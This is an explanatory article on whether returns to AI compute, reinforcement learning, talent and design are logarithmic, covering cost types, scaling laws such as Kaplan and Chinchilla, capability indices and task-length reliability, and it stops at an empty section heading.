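# Logarithmic returns and cost structure in AI development: compute, reinforcement learning, talent and design

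## The inputs, the returns and the three kinds of cost

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) improve their models by spending more on computing power, training, researchers and the software around the model. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, offered a rule of thumb for most of this spending in *Three Observations*, a short post on the economics of AI from February 2025. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Under this rule, each equal step of improvement requires multiplying the resources by the same factor, so adding a fixed amount each time improves the model less and less. Altman also wrote that the gains had been predictable over many factors of ten, and that developers could apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting them.

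The resources he meant were chiefly training compute (the computation used to build a model), data, and inference compute (the computation used to run it). He did not mention researchers or product design. Microsoft's chief executive soon repeated the idea in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Satya Nadella* (2025), crediting "Sam and others" with the thought that intelligence is the log of compute and inferring that companies with a lot of compute would win. Neither man claimed that talent and design also give logarithmic returns, so that claim needs separate evidence.

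### What developers spend on

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The computation depends on the amount of text and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the usual approximation of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Part of the cost of data is therefore the cost of compute, since doubling the text also doubles the computation.

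Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and the training software adjusts it according to whether it succeeded. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company's chief scientist says that pretraining creates the model's abilities and that RL training, along with prompting and other techniques, draws them out. He adds that progress in algorithms can blur the line between the stages.

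Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses when someone runs it. Developers can use more of it on each task to get a better result, which is called inference scaling. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In sequential scaling, the model writes a longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning text before its answer. In parallel scaling, it makes many separate attempts, and a vote or a selection step picks one.

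Research talent means the scientists and engineers who find better methods. One result of their work is algorithmic efficiency, which means getting the same capability from less compute. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year.

Design covers everything that makes a model more useful without changing the model itself. It includes interfaces, product work and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a control loop. In an older report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, projected that a billion-dollar version of a language model would reach a pass rate of only about 80 per cent on one test, and a trillion-dollar version about 90 per cent. Users had already beaten both figures through this kind of work, by applying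 existing models more inventively.

### What a logarithmic return is

Returns are logarithmic when output rises by a fixed amount each time the input grows by a fixed factor. In symbols, y = a + b log x, where x is the input, y is the output, a sets the starting level and b sets the size of each increase. The table uses illustrative numbers to compare the simplest case (a = 0, b = 1, logarithms to base ten) with three other relationships that people often confuse with it.

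| Input | Logarithmic | Linear | Power law (exponent 0.05) | S-curve with a ceiling of 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.12 | 27% |
| 100 | 2 | 100 | 1.26 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,000 | 1.41 | 95% |

With linear returns, ten times the input gives ten times the output, and the thousandth dollar buys as much as the first. With logarithmic returns, output keeps rising, but each step takes ten times as much extra input as the one before. The first step in the table takes 9 extra units of input, the second takes 90 and the third takes 900.

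In a power law, y = k x^p, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by a fixed factor, whereas in a logarithmic relation it adds a fixed amount. When the exponent p is very small, the two are hard to tell apart over a limited range. The power law in the table, for example, climbs in nearly equal steps of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.15. The two curves diverge clearly only over enormous ranges. After the input had grown by twenty orders of magnitude, the power law would reach 10, while a logarithmic curve with the same first step would reach about 3.4.

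The exponent of 0.05 comes from measurements OpenAI published in 2020 of how loss falls as compute grows. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks AI scaling yields too little per unit of resources, works through these measurements in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, it rose as compute to the power 0.05. Doubling accuracy then takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times.

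Later formulas add a floor. The version that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe as widely used is

loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and researchers fit the remaining constants to data. The two fractions shrink as the model and its training text grow. E does not shrink. Researchers often attribute it to the unpredictability of text itself, which no amount of training can remove.

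An S-curve starts slowly, climbs steeply and flattens near a ceiling. Test scores tend to follow one, because no model can answer more than 100 per cent of the questions. Forecasters therefore often predict the loss from a power law first, then convert it into test accuracy with an S-shaped function, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues explain. The steep middle of an S-curve looks almost straight when each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase. Somebody who tested only mid-range models could easily mistake it for a logarithmic return and not expect the scores to flatten.

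The shape of the returns depends on how output is measured. Suppose a test score rises by one point with every tenfold increase in compute. Returns are logarithmic if output is measured by the score, but linear if it is measured by ten to the power of the score. The choice of measure is explicit when output is reported as a benchmark score or loss, but not when it is described as "intelligence". Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to Altman's rule for this reason, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. In the post that states the rule, Altman also switches measures, from intelligence to its economic value, which he says rises much faster.

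OpenAI's chief scientist proposes loss, also called log-perplexity, as a common yardstick for developers. On the company's main evaluation data, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A more recent model, which began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, scored about 0.76. Small differences in loss therefore separate very different systems. The chief scientist concedes two weaknesses that affect how well loss measures returns. It misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss, and nobody knows how low loss can go. As models approach that limit, he expects loss to fall more slowly even as each small reduction brings a larger jump in ability.

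### From logarithmic returns to steady progress

Logarithmic returns produce steady progress if the input grows exponentially. If a developer multiplies its compute by a factor g every year, the logarithm of compute rises by log g each year, so output rises by a constant b log g each year. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At fourfold growth, output in the table's logarithmic column would rise by 0.6 points a year. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would halve to 0.3 points.

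Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing about the returns to research in general rather than about AI, calls this the linear-output corollary of a "law of logarithmic returns". The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reasoned in the opposite direction in 1978. He observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a roughly constant rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, and concluded that the returns must be logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt also notes that the argument has a limit, because a field can draw an exponentially growing share of the economy for some decades but not indefinitely.

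### Upfront, per-use and per-period costs

Two inputs can have identical returns and still affect a developer's finances very differently, because the developer pays for them at different times.

- An upfront cost is money that a developer spends once per model, whatever the later use.
- A per-use cost is money that it spends again every time the model answers a query or does a task.
- A per-period cost is money that it spends every month or year regardless of use, such as salaries.

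This classification sorts costs by the event that triggers the spending, not by the thing bought. As Patel remarked to Nadella, a company that owns data centres can train a model on its chips and later run it on the same chips. The chip hours used for training are an upfront cost, and those used to answer customers are a per-use cost.

If F is the upfront cost, N the number of uses and v the per-use cost, then

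average cost per use = F/N + v

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, and the model costs 30 cents a query to run, however many queries it handles. Over 10 billion queries, training adds 10 cents a query, so the average cost is 40 cents. Over 100 billion queries, training adds 1 cent, and the average falls to 31 cents.

Total running costs overtake the training cost once N exceeds F/v, which is about 3.3 billion queries in this example. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues apply the same division to the carbon emissions of BLOOM, an openly available language model from 2022. Training it, including manufacturing the hardware, emitted 50.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Each use emits at least 368 milligrams, so about 137 million uses would match the emissions from training. A service that handles billions of queries a day would pass that number within hours.

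With logarithmic returns, the difference between F and v matters much more, because every further step multiplies one or the other. Suppose the developer in the example expects 100 billion queries and can get the same improvement from ten times the training or from ten times the inference compute on every query. The larger training run costs $10 billion and raises the average cost per query from 31 cents to 40 cents, if running costs stay the same. The extra inference raises it to $3.01. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, Forethought, 2025) compares the traditional business of selling language models to selling software, which has large development costs and a low cost for each additional customer. Heavy inference scaling would remove that advantage.

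The comparison is somewhat too favourable to training. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for every token, so a larger pretrained model usually has a higher v as well as a higher F, and the developer pays the higher v even on trivial questions. Inference compute is easier to ration. Ord gives the example of spending a thousand times the normal amount on a deep mathematics problem and the normal amount on everything else.

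The formula also describes a single moment. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year, as chips improve and smaller models catch up with larger ones. Altman's figure is about tenfold. At those rates, a 30-cent task would cost 3 to 6 cents a year later. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, since small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them. A customer who always wants the newest model for the hardest tasks will not see the saving.

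Dividing per-period costs by the number of uses in the same period makes them fit the formula. A payroll of $2 billion a year comes to 2 cents a query for a company that answers 100 billion queries a year. Like training costs, salaries cost less per query as use grows. But a company that stops building new models and keeps selling its old one has no further training costs, though it still has to pay the staff it keeps.

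Most inputs involve more than one kind of cost. The table lists each input under its main cost and notes its usual effect on the other two.

| Input | Main kind of cost | What the developer pays for | Effect on other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Upfront | A large training run for each new model | A larger model costs more per token to run |
| RL training | Upfront | The model's practice attempts and the adjustments that follow | Longer chains of thought raise the per-use cost |
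| Inference compute | Per use | Computation for every token the model reads or writes | Renewed spending with every query |
| Research talent | Per period | Salaries of scientists and engineers | Better algorithms can lower both training and running costs |
| Design | Mixed | Building a scaffold or interface (upfront) and maintaining it (per period) | Extra model calls by a scaffold raise the per-use cost |

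## Why the returns look logarithmic

Returns can look logarithmic because people solve the easier problems first, and each new problem then takes a constant factor more resources than the last. They can also look logarithmic because the scale used to report results shrinks the later gains, however hard the problems are. Claims about AI progress often mix these two explanations, which require different evidence.

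### Rescher's argument from the history of science

In *Scientific Progress* (1978), Nicholas Rescher inferred the logarithmic law from steady discovery under exponentially growing resources. The inference is simple algebra. Let R = R₀e^(gt) be the resources after t years, growing at rate g, and let D = ct be the number of discoveries so far. Then

t = (1/g) ln(R/R₀), and so D = (c/g) ln(R/R₀)

Resources that grow by 10 per cent a year take about 24 years to grow tenfold. A field that makes ten first-rate discoveries a year therefore makes about 240 during each tenfold increase, however large its budget has become.

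The algebra is sound, but it counts the effects of everything else that changed over the same decades as effects of spending. If instruments became cheaper and better then, the returns to spending alone were worse than logarithmic.

Exponential growth also makes it hard to tell whether discovery depends on this year's resources or on the total spent so far, because both rise in proportion. If growth stops and the annual budget stays flat, the total still rises, but each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so progress that depends on the logarithm of the total slows down. Rescher expected this kind of slowdown, arguing that science in an economy without growth would show "logarithmic retardation", a phrase that *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981) quotes from Rescher's book.

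According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher (1928—)*, Rescher also stated the law in terms of information, with knowledge as the logarithm of the available information. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of one of his later books questions the measurement behind such laws. Rescher estimated a finding's importance partly from how often people would have occasion to cite it. The reviewer objects that people may seldom need a tool that nothing else can replace, and that authors sometimes cite work at length to discredit it. The law depends on someone's judgment of which discoveries are first-rate.

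### Cotton-Barratt's argument from the spread of costs

Rescher attributed the law to the limits of scientific instruments, an explanation that covers only some fields. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, gave a more general explanation, which he derived before coming across Rescher's work. He treats a field as many separate, one-off problems, each of which takes some amount of resources to solve and brings some benefit. He assumes that the resources needed are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that problems needing more resources are on average no more valuable, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest.

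Suppose a field has ten problems that cost between $1,000 and $10,000 to solve, ten that cost between $10,000 and $100,000, and so on. Each problem costs about 26 per cent more than the one before, and researchers solve the cheapest first. The last column of the table shows what happens if the field has only 40 problems.

| Total budget | Problems solved, endless supply | Problems solved, 40 in all |
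|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| $100,000 | 14 | 14 |
| $1 million | 24 | 24 |
| $10 million | 34 | 34 |
| $100 million | 44 | 40 |
| $1 billion | 54 | 40 |

The ten problems in the lowest band cost about $35,000 together, and the next ten cost about $348,000. Each band costs ten times as much as the one below it, so earlier spending soon becomes a small part of the total. From $100,000 upwards, each tenfold increase in the budget is enough to solve ten more problems, until the problems run out. If all the problems are equally valuable, the return is logarithmic.

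The shape of the returns depends heavily on what we assume about benefits. If a problem that costs ten times as much to solve were also worth ten times as much, every dollar would buy the same benefit and returns would be linear.

The order in which researchers tackle the problems matters less. If they knew every cost and benefit, they would start with the problems that offer the most benefit per dollar. Cotton-Barratt notes that these ratios also span several orders of magnitude, which again gives roughly logarithmic returns over a middle range. Without any such knowledge, researchers might fund all the problems equally at once, a case Cotton-Barratt modelled in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5 per cent harder than the last. Doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of an extra unit by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would give a factor of 2. With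 200 problems, and so a wider range of difficulty, the factor was 1.9.

As evidence, Cotton-Barratt cites drug approvals in the United States, which have risen roughly linearly while resources rose exponentially. Cotton-Barratt concedes that using up the easy targets may not be the only cause.

The argument is about people choosing projects, so it applies most directly to research. It would apply to a training run only if what a model learns also comes in pieces that require amounts of compute spread over many orders of magnitude, and drug approvals are not evidence of that.

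### Young fields and exhausted ones

The table also shows that the logarithmic law should fail at both low and high spending. Extending the pattern backwards from the middle rows would give 4 problems solved at $10,000 and minus 6 at $1,000. The actual figures are 5 and 1, because a new field has not yet used up its cheapest problems. At the high end, a field with 40 problems has solved them all by about $39 million, so further spending produces no more solutions.

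Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. He measured investment by the number of contributors to a field and returns by the number of first-rate contributors. The law held except in the early phases, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. If a field grows from 100 to 10,000 contributors, a square-root law predicts ten times as many first-rate contributors, while the simplest logarithmic law predicts only twice as many.

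Even in mature fields, the ratio of returns to the logarithm of investment fluctuated strongly, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science advances in cycles. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of eminent people may be a poor measure of progress. Still, the exception for young fields is a reason for caution about any input that developers have only recently begun to buy in quantity, because its early returns may be better than logarithmic and may not last.

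### How the yardstick changes the curve

The measured returns also depend heavily on what one counts. In Wagner-Döbler's study, nineteenth-century mathematics had constant or increasing returns when judged by new formulas, theorems and axioms instead of first-rate contributors.

An OECD volume describes a similar dispute over crop yields, whose growth slowed from 1.5 to 1.0 per cent a year while research effort stayed constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors would take this as evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. Others reply that the same effort kept adding the same absolute amount to the yield. Both descriptions can be true, because a yield that gains 1.5 units every year grows by 1.5 per cent at 100 units and by 1.0 per cent at 150.

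Diminishing returns can look like rapid progress when they are measured differently. Suppose that a factory's managers find ten more ways to save money with each tenfold rise in cumulative output, and that each one cuts the unit cost by 5 per cent. The number of improvements is then logarithmic in output. But the cuts multiply, so the unit cost falls by 40 per cent with every tenfold rise, which is a power law. Cotton-Barratt explains the steady fall of manufacturing costs in this way, and suggests that the same mechanism explains Moore's law, the long exponential improvement of computer chips, and the rising cost of new drugs.

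Measures of AI models differ in the same way. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas that connect them. The table applies these formulas to invented starting values. Each row has 90 times the training compute of the row above, roughly the factor that halves the reducible part of the loss under one well-known fit.

| Training compute | Loss above its floor | Benchmark accuracy | Idealised capability index | Time horizon (steps) |
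|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 2% | 0 | 17 |
| 90 | 0.02 | 14% | 1 | 35 |
| 8,100 | 0.01 | 37% | 2 | 69 |
| 729,000 | 0.005 | 61% | 3 | 139 |
| 66 million | 0.0025 | 78% | 4 | 277 |
| 5.9 billion | 0.00125 | 88% | 5 | 555 |

The columns differ only in their unit. With each row, the loss falls by a smaller amount, the index (which stands for any scale that follows the logarithm of compute) rises by one unit, and the time horizon doubles. Benchmark accuracy rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again.

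**Benchmark accuracy.** The accuracy column assumes that an answer takes 100 tokens and that one wrong token spoils it. If L is the loss above its floor and T the number of tokens, the chance of a correct answer is

accuracy = e^(−LT)

Plotted against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-curve, with the nearly straight middle that such curves usually have. The steps from 14 to 37 to 61 per cent are almost equal, and another step of that size would give 84 per cent, but the figure in the table is 78.

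The mix of questions in a test also affects the shape of the curve. If the compute that questions require is spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, the score rises in a long straight line against the logarithm of compute, for the same reason as the number of solved problems in Cotton-Barratt's field. If the questions are all about equally hard, the score rises steeply over a short range. Fogelson and colleagues observe that designers do not usually choose this spread deliberately.

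**The Epoch Capabilities Index.** A single test can rank models only while they are neither hopeless at it nor nearly perfect. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, α is a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50 per cent. With a slope of 1, being one unit better gives 73 per cent, two units 88 and three units 95. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores together. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated and rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities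 Index.

The index thus measures how well a model generally does on the benchmarks in the collection, without regard to price or speed. Its zero and unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, and set the unit by fixing that test's slope at 1.

On this scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Within three families of Llama models, each with its own fixed training recipe, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units on average. This is the closest thing to a direct confirmation of Altman's rule, but part of the straight line comes from the method. Ho and colleagues used no compute data to build the index, but they chose an S-shaped function partly because benchmark scores already follow an S-curve against the logarithm of compute. Undoing that curve leaves something close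 to the logarithm of compute.

**Time horizon.** METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. It measures task difficulty in human working time, not how long the model itself works or how long people can safely leave it unsupervised.

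Ho and colleagues compared their capability scores with METR's results and found a close fit (R² = 0.85) for

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58), in minutes

Equal steps on the index therefore multiply the time horizon by equal factors. GPT-4 has a capability score of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65, so the two steps are about the same size (0.49 and 0.56). The formula converts these scores to time horizons of roughly 4 minutes, 23 minutes and 3 hours. In minutes, the second step is about eight times as large as the first.

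Combining this formula with the result for compute turns a logarithmic return on the index into a power law for the time horizon. Ten times the compute adds 0.39 units to the index and multiplies the time horizon by about four. Steady yearly gains on the index therefore correspond to exponential growth in the time horizon. The factor of four is rough, because it ranges from about three to more than five when the three Llama families are taken separately.

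### Small gains in reliability and long tasks

An argument about reliability explains why time horizon might behave like this. A long task consists of many steps, and a small improvement at each step adds up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, assume that a model gets each step right with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives the longest task the model can manage:

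H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right can complete a task of about 7 steps half the time. At 99 per cent accuracy it can manage 69 steps, at 99.9 per cent 693, and at 99.99 per cent 6,931. The gains in accuracy shrink from 9 points to 0.9 and then to 0.09, yet each makes the task about ten times longer. When errors are rare, the length of task a model can manage is inversely proportional to its error rate. Progress would seem to have almost stopped if it were measured only by accuracy on single steps.

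The same model has a shorter horizon when the user requires a higher success rate. If the required rate is 80 per cent, the model with 99 per cent accuracy can complete 22 steps instead of 69. Improvements in accuracy lengthen both horizons by the same factor.

Sinha and colleagues also tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn would take 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models lasted more turns, and the benefit of size did not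 appear to shrink, but no family had more than four sizes and the team chose not to fit a scaling law.

The short runs suggest that accuracy does not stay constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even with a perfect record, they were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone also reduced accuracy somewhat. Larger models were just as prone to repeat their own errors, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

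Research on AI agents, models that act through software tools over many steps, suggests the same. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third of long tasks to 44 per cent in the last third, and agents seldom recovered from an error. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with results from 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. The formula predicted that it would complete 33 per cent of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22 per cent.

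The average across all ten models in that study, however, fell from 76 per cent on short tasks to 50 per cent on long ones, where the same calculation gives about 34 per cent. It did not fall further on the longest tasks. Agents can sometimes repair a mistake, which the formula rules out, and longer tasks are not always harder at each step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that length alone does not explain reliability. It cites a system that completed a million-step task by splitting it up and checking for errors locally. The formula therefore explains how time horizons can lengthen quickly while accuracy per step barely changes, but it cannot predict how quickly they will lengthen.

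### Whether any scale has equal steps

The returns to general capability can be called logarithmic only if capability is measured on a scale where each added unit is the same amount of improvement, just as an extra centimetre is the same length on a child as on an adult. There are good reasons to doubt that such a scale exists.

The value of a point on a benchmark depends on which questions the designers included. The size of a step on the Epoch index depends on the S-curve that Ho and colleagues chose, under which a rise from 50 to 73 per cent on a test is as large an improvement as a rise from 73 to 88. A differently shaped curve could keep the models in much the same order but change the gaps between them. Ho and colleagues say it is unclear what a score of 3 means. They also acknowledge that a single number hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than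 expected from their scores on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images.

Minutes of human work are not obviously units of ability, even though time horizon has a true zero and twice as many minutes is twice as long. By the formula above, GPT-5 added about 158 minutes to the 23 that GPT-4.5 had reached. If minutes measured capability, that one step would be about seven times as large as all earlier progress in AI. Few people would accept that. The alternative is that capability follows the logarithm of the minutes, but METR's measurements don't require this either.

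Games come closest to measuring performance in real units. Chess players use the Elo rating, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points from each tenfold increase in compute. Its returns are logarithmic in rating points but linear in odds, which go from 1:1 to 10:1 to 100:1. Its share of wins goes from 50 to 91 to 99 per cent, after which it can rise by less than one percentage point. Fogelson and colleagues report that several studies of board games found ratings rising in step with the logarithm of training compute. All three measures have a clear meaning only because winning is the whole aim of the game.

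Outside games, the right measure depends on the user's purpose. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the AI's code every few hours and wants fewer mistakes between checks. As accuracy nears 100 per cent, this engineer will notice a shrinking difference between the most expensive models and cheaper ones that improve only with general technical progress. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task at a tolerable error rate, and will keep noticing a difference. Whether further spending on a model pays off depends on which engineer is the more typical customer.

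One way around the problem is to measure how much compute a fixed task takes, such as reaching a particular score on a particular test, instead of measuring capability. The result doesn't depend on the scale used for the scores. If one method needs a sixth of the compute of another to pass the same test, that stays true whether people report the pass as a percentage, an index score or a number of hours. Ho and colleagues measure gains in algorithmic efficiency this way. Their central estimate is that the required training compute falls sixfold each year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold.

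The reply works best for tasks that models of different generations can all complete. Ho and colleagues seldom had such matched pairs, so they estimated the compute saving from the slope of capability against compute, and that estimate again depends on how the capability index is spaced. The saving can also differ between tasks. The compute needed for a fixed task shows how much less an old achievement now requires, but not how much better the newest model is.

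Unless someone names the measure, the claim that returns are logarithmic means little more than that extra input still helps, because any curve that keeps rising can be made logarithmic or linear by choosing a suitable scale. Naming the measure makes the claim useful because it can then be proved wrong. If ten times the compute has added 0.39 units to the index so far, the next tenfold increase should add about 0.39 more. The claim still doesn't establish whether that next step is worth ten times the price.

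## Pretraining compute: a cost paid once per model

Researchers have measured the returns to pretraining compute more thoroughly than those to any other input. They can train hundreds of models that differ only in size and amount of training text, then compare how well each predicts text it has not seen. The prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as compute grows, but each further reduction requires far more compute than the last.

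### From compute to loss

For every token of training text, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. This takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. A model with 1 billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 1 billion × 20 billion operations, or 1.2 × 10^20.

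The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of 7 per cent has a loss of about 2.66. At 26 per cent the loss is about 1.35, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of 100 per cent would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, made the OpenAI measurements behind the exponent of 0.05. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget C, the loss followed

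L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C₀ is a constant of about 2.7 × 10^28 operations. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. They saw no bend at the upper end, but pointed out that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

Multiplying compute by a factor f divides the loss by f^0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2^20 times the compute, the millionfold increase mentioned earlier. A tenfold increase in compute divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which is a reduction of about 11 per cent.

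Later estimates of the exponent are close to this one. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates roughly one twentieth from a different collection of models. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the published scaling laws that the paper compares have similar slopes between about 10^19 and 10^22 operations, where most of the data lie, but diverge strongly outside that range. GPT-4 is well above the range, at about 2 × 10^25 operations.

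*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) suggests that 0.05 may be an average of two phases. A single power law fitted to its data had an exponent of 0.044, but a more flexible curve had exponents of about 0.115 for small models and 0.032 for large ones. If this is right, the 2020 law somewhat overestimates the gains from large training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, advises treating any such law as a local description of the data, not a universal theorem.

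### Why a small exponent looks logarithmic

Let L₀ be the loss at some starting budget C₁. A power law with exponent p can be written as an exponential function of the logarithm of compute:

L/L₀ = (C/C₁)^(−p) = e^(−p ln(C/C₁))

For small x, e^(−x) is close to 1 − x. If p is small enough that p ln(C/C₁) is also small, then

L/L₀ ≈ 1 − p ln(C/C₁)

This is a logarithmic relation, in which every tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by the same amount. With p = 0.05, that amount is 0.05 × ln 10, or 11.5 per cent, of the starting loss. The table compares this approximation with the exact power law for a starting loss of 100.

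| Growth in compute | Loss under the power law | Loss under the logarithmic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 10 times | 89 | 88 |
| 100 times | 79 | 77 |
| 1,000 times | 71 | 65 |
| 1 million times | 50 | 31 |
| 1 billion times | 35 | −4 |

Over two orders of magnitude, the two columns differ by less than the noise in many experiments, but over nine they diverge so far that the logarithmic approximation gives a negative loss, which is impossible. With an exponent of 0.5, the approximation would fail at the first tenfold increase, giving a loss of −15 instead of 32.

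The returns to compute are slightly worse than logarithmic when measured by loss, because each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining loss by 11 per cent and so removes less than the one before. They are slightly better than logarithmic when measured by one divided by the loss, but a developer planning the next one or two tenfold increases can ignore the difference.

### What the Chinchilla law changed

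According to the advice published with the 2020 scaling law, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice and built very large models, most of which they trained on about 300 billion tokens.

After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. They found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters on about 3.2 times as many tokens. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model and normally shrinks towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same learning-rate schedule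 for runs of every length, so models measured partway through had not yet benefited from the small final adjustments. This made training on less text look less effective than it was.

A model called Chinchilla was trained to test the conclusion. It used the same training compute as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters, but had 70 billion parameters and about four times as much training text. Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 60 per cent for Gopher. Because it was a quarter of the size, Chinchilla also needed far less compute to run.

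The Chinchilla law is the three-part formula introduced earlier, loss = E + A/P^α + B/D^β. Its main novelty for the question of returns is the floor E, which Hoffmann and colleagues estimated at 1.69. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart, found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and corrected the floor to 1.82. The corrected formula implies an optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches Chinchilla itself, whereas the original formula implied about 70.

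When a developer divides the budget well, the part of the loss above the floor follows a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.18 under the corrected fit. The table applies that fit to increasingly large budgets, and those in the last rows are far larger than any used in the experiments.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Cut in total loss from the row above |
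|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.488 | 2.306 | |
| 10^22 | 0.324 | 2.141 | 7.1% |
| 10^23 | 0.215 | 2.032 | 5.1% |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 1.960 | 3.6% |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 1.912 | 2.4% |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 1.880 | 1.7% |

Under the 2020 law, total loss would fall by 11 per cent with each row. With a floor, the reductions shrink quickly, and returns measured by total loss are clearly worse than logarithmic. But the avoidable loss, the part that training can remove, still falls by a third with each row. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute under the corrected fit and about 88 times under the original, compared with a million times to halve the total loss under the 2020 law.

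Which column matters depends on how the remaining errors affect a task. If one mistake ruins the task, as in the earlier reliability formula, halving the avoidable loss could double the length of task a model can complete, even though the total loss barely changes. The floor therefore matters a great deal, but researchers can't observe it directly. They infer it from the bend in the curve, and a small change in their estimate greatly changes how much avoidable loss they calculate the best models have left.

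### The scaling paradox

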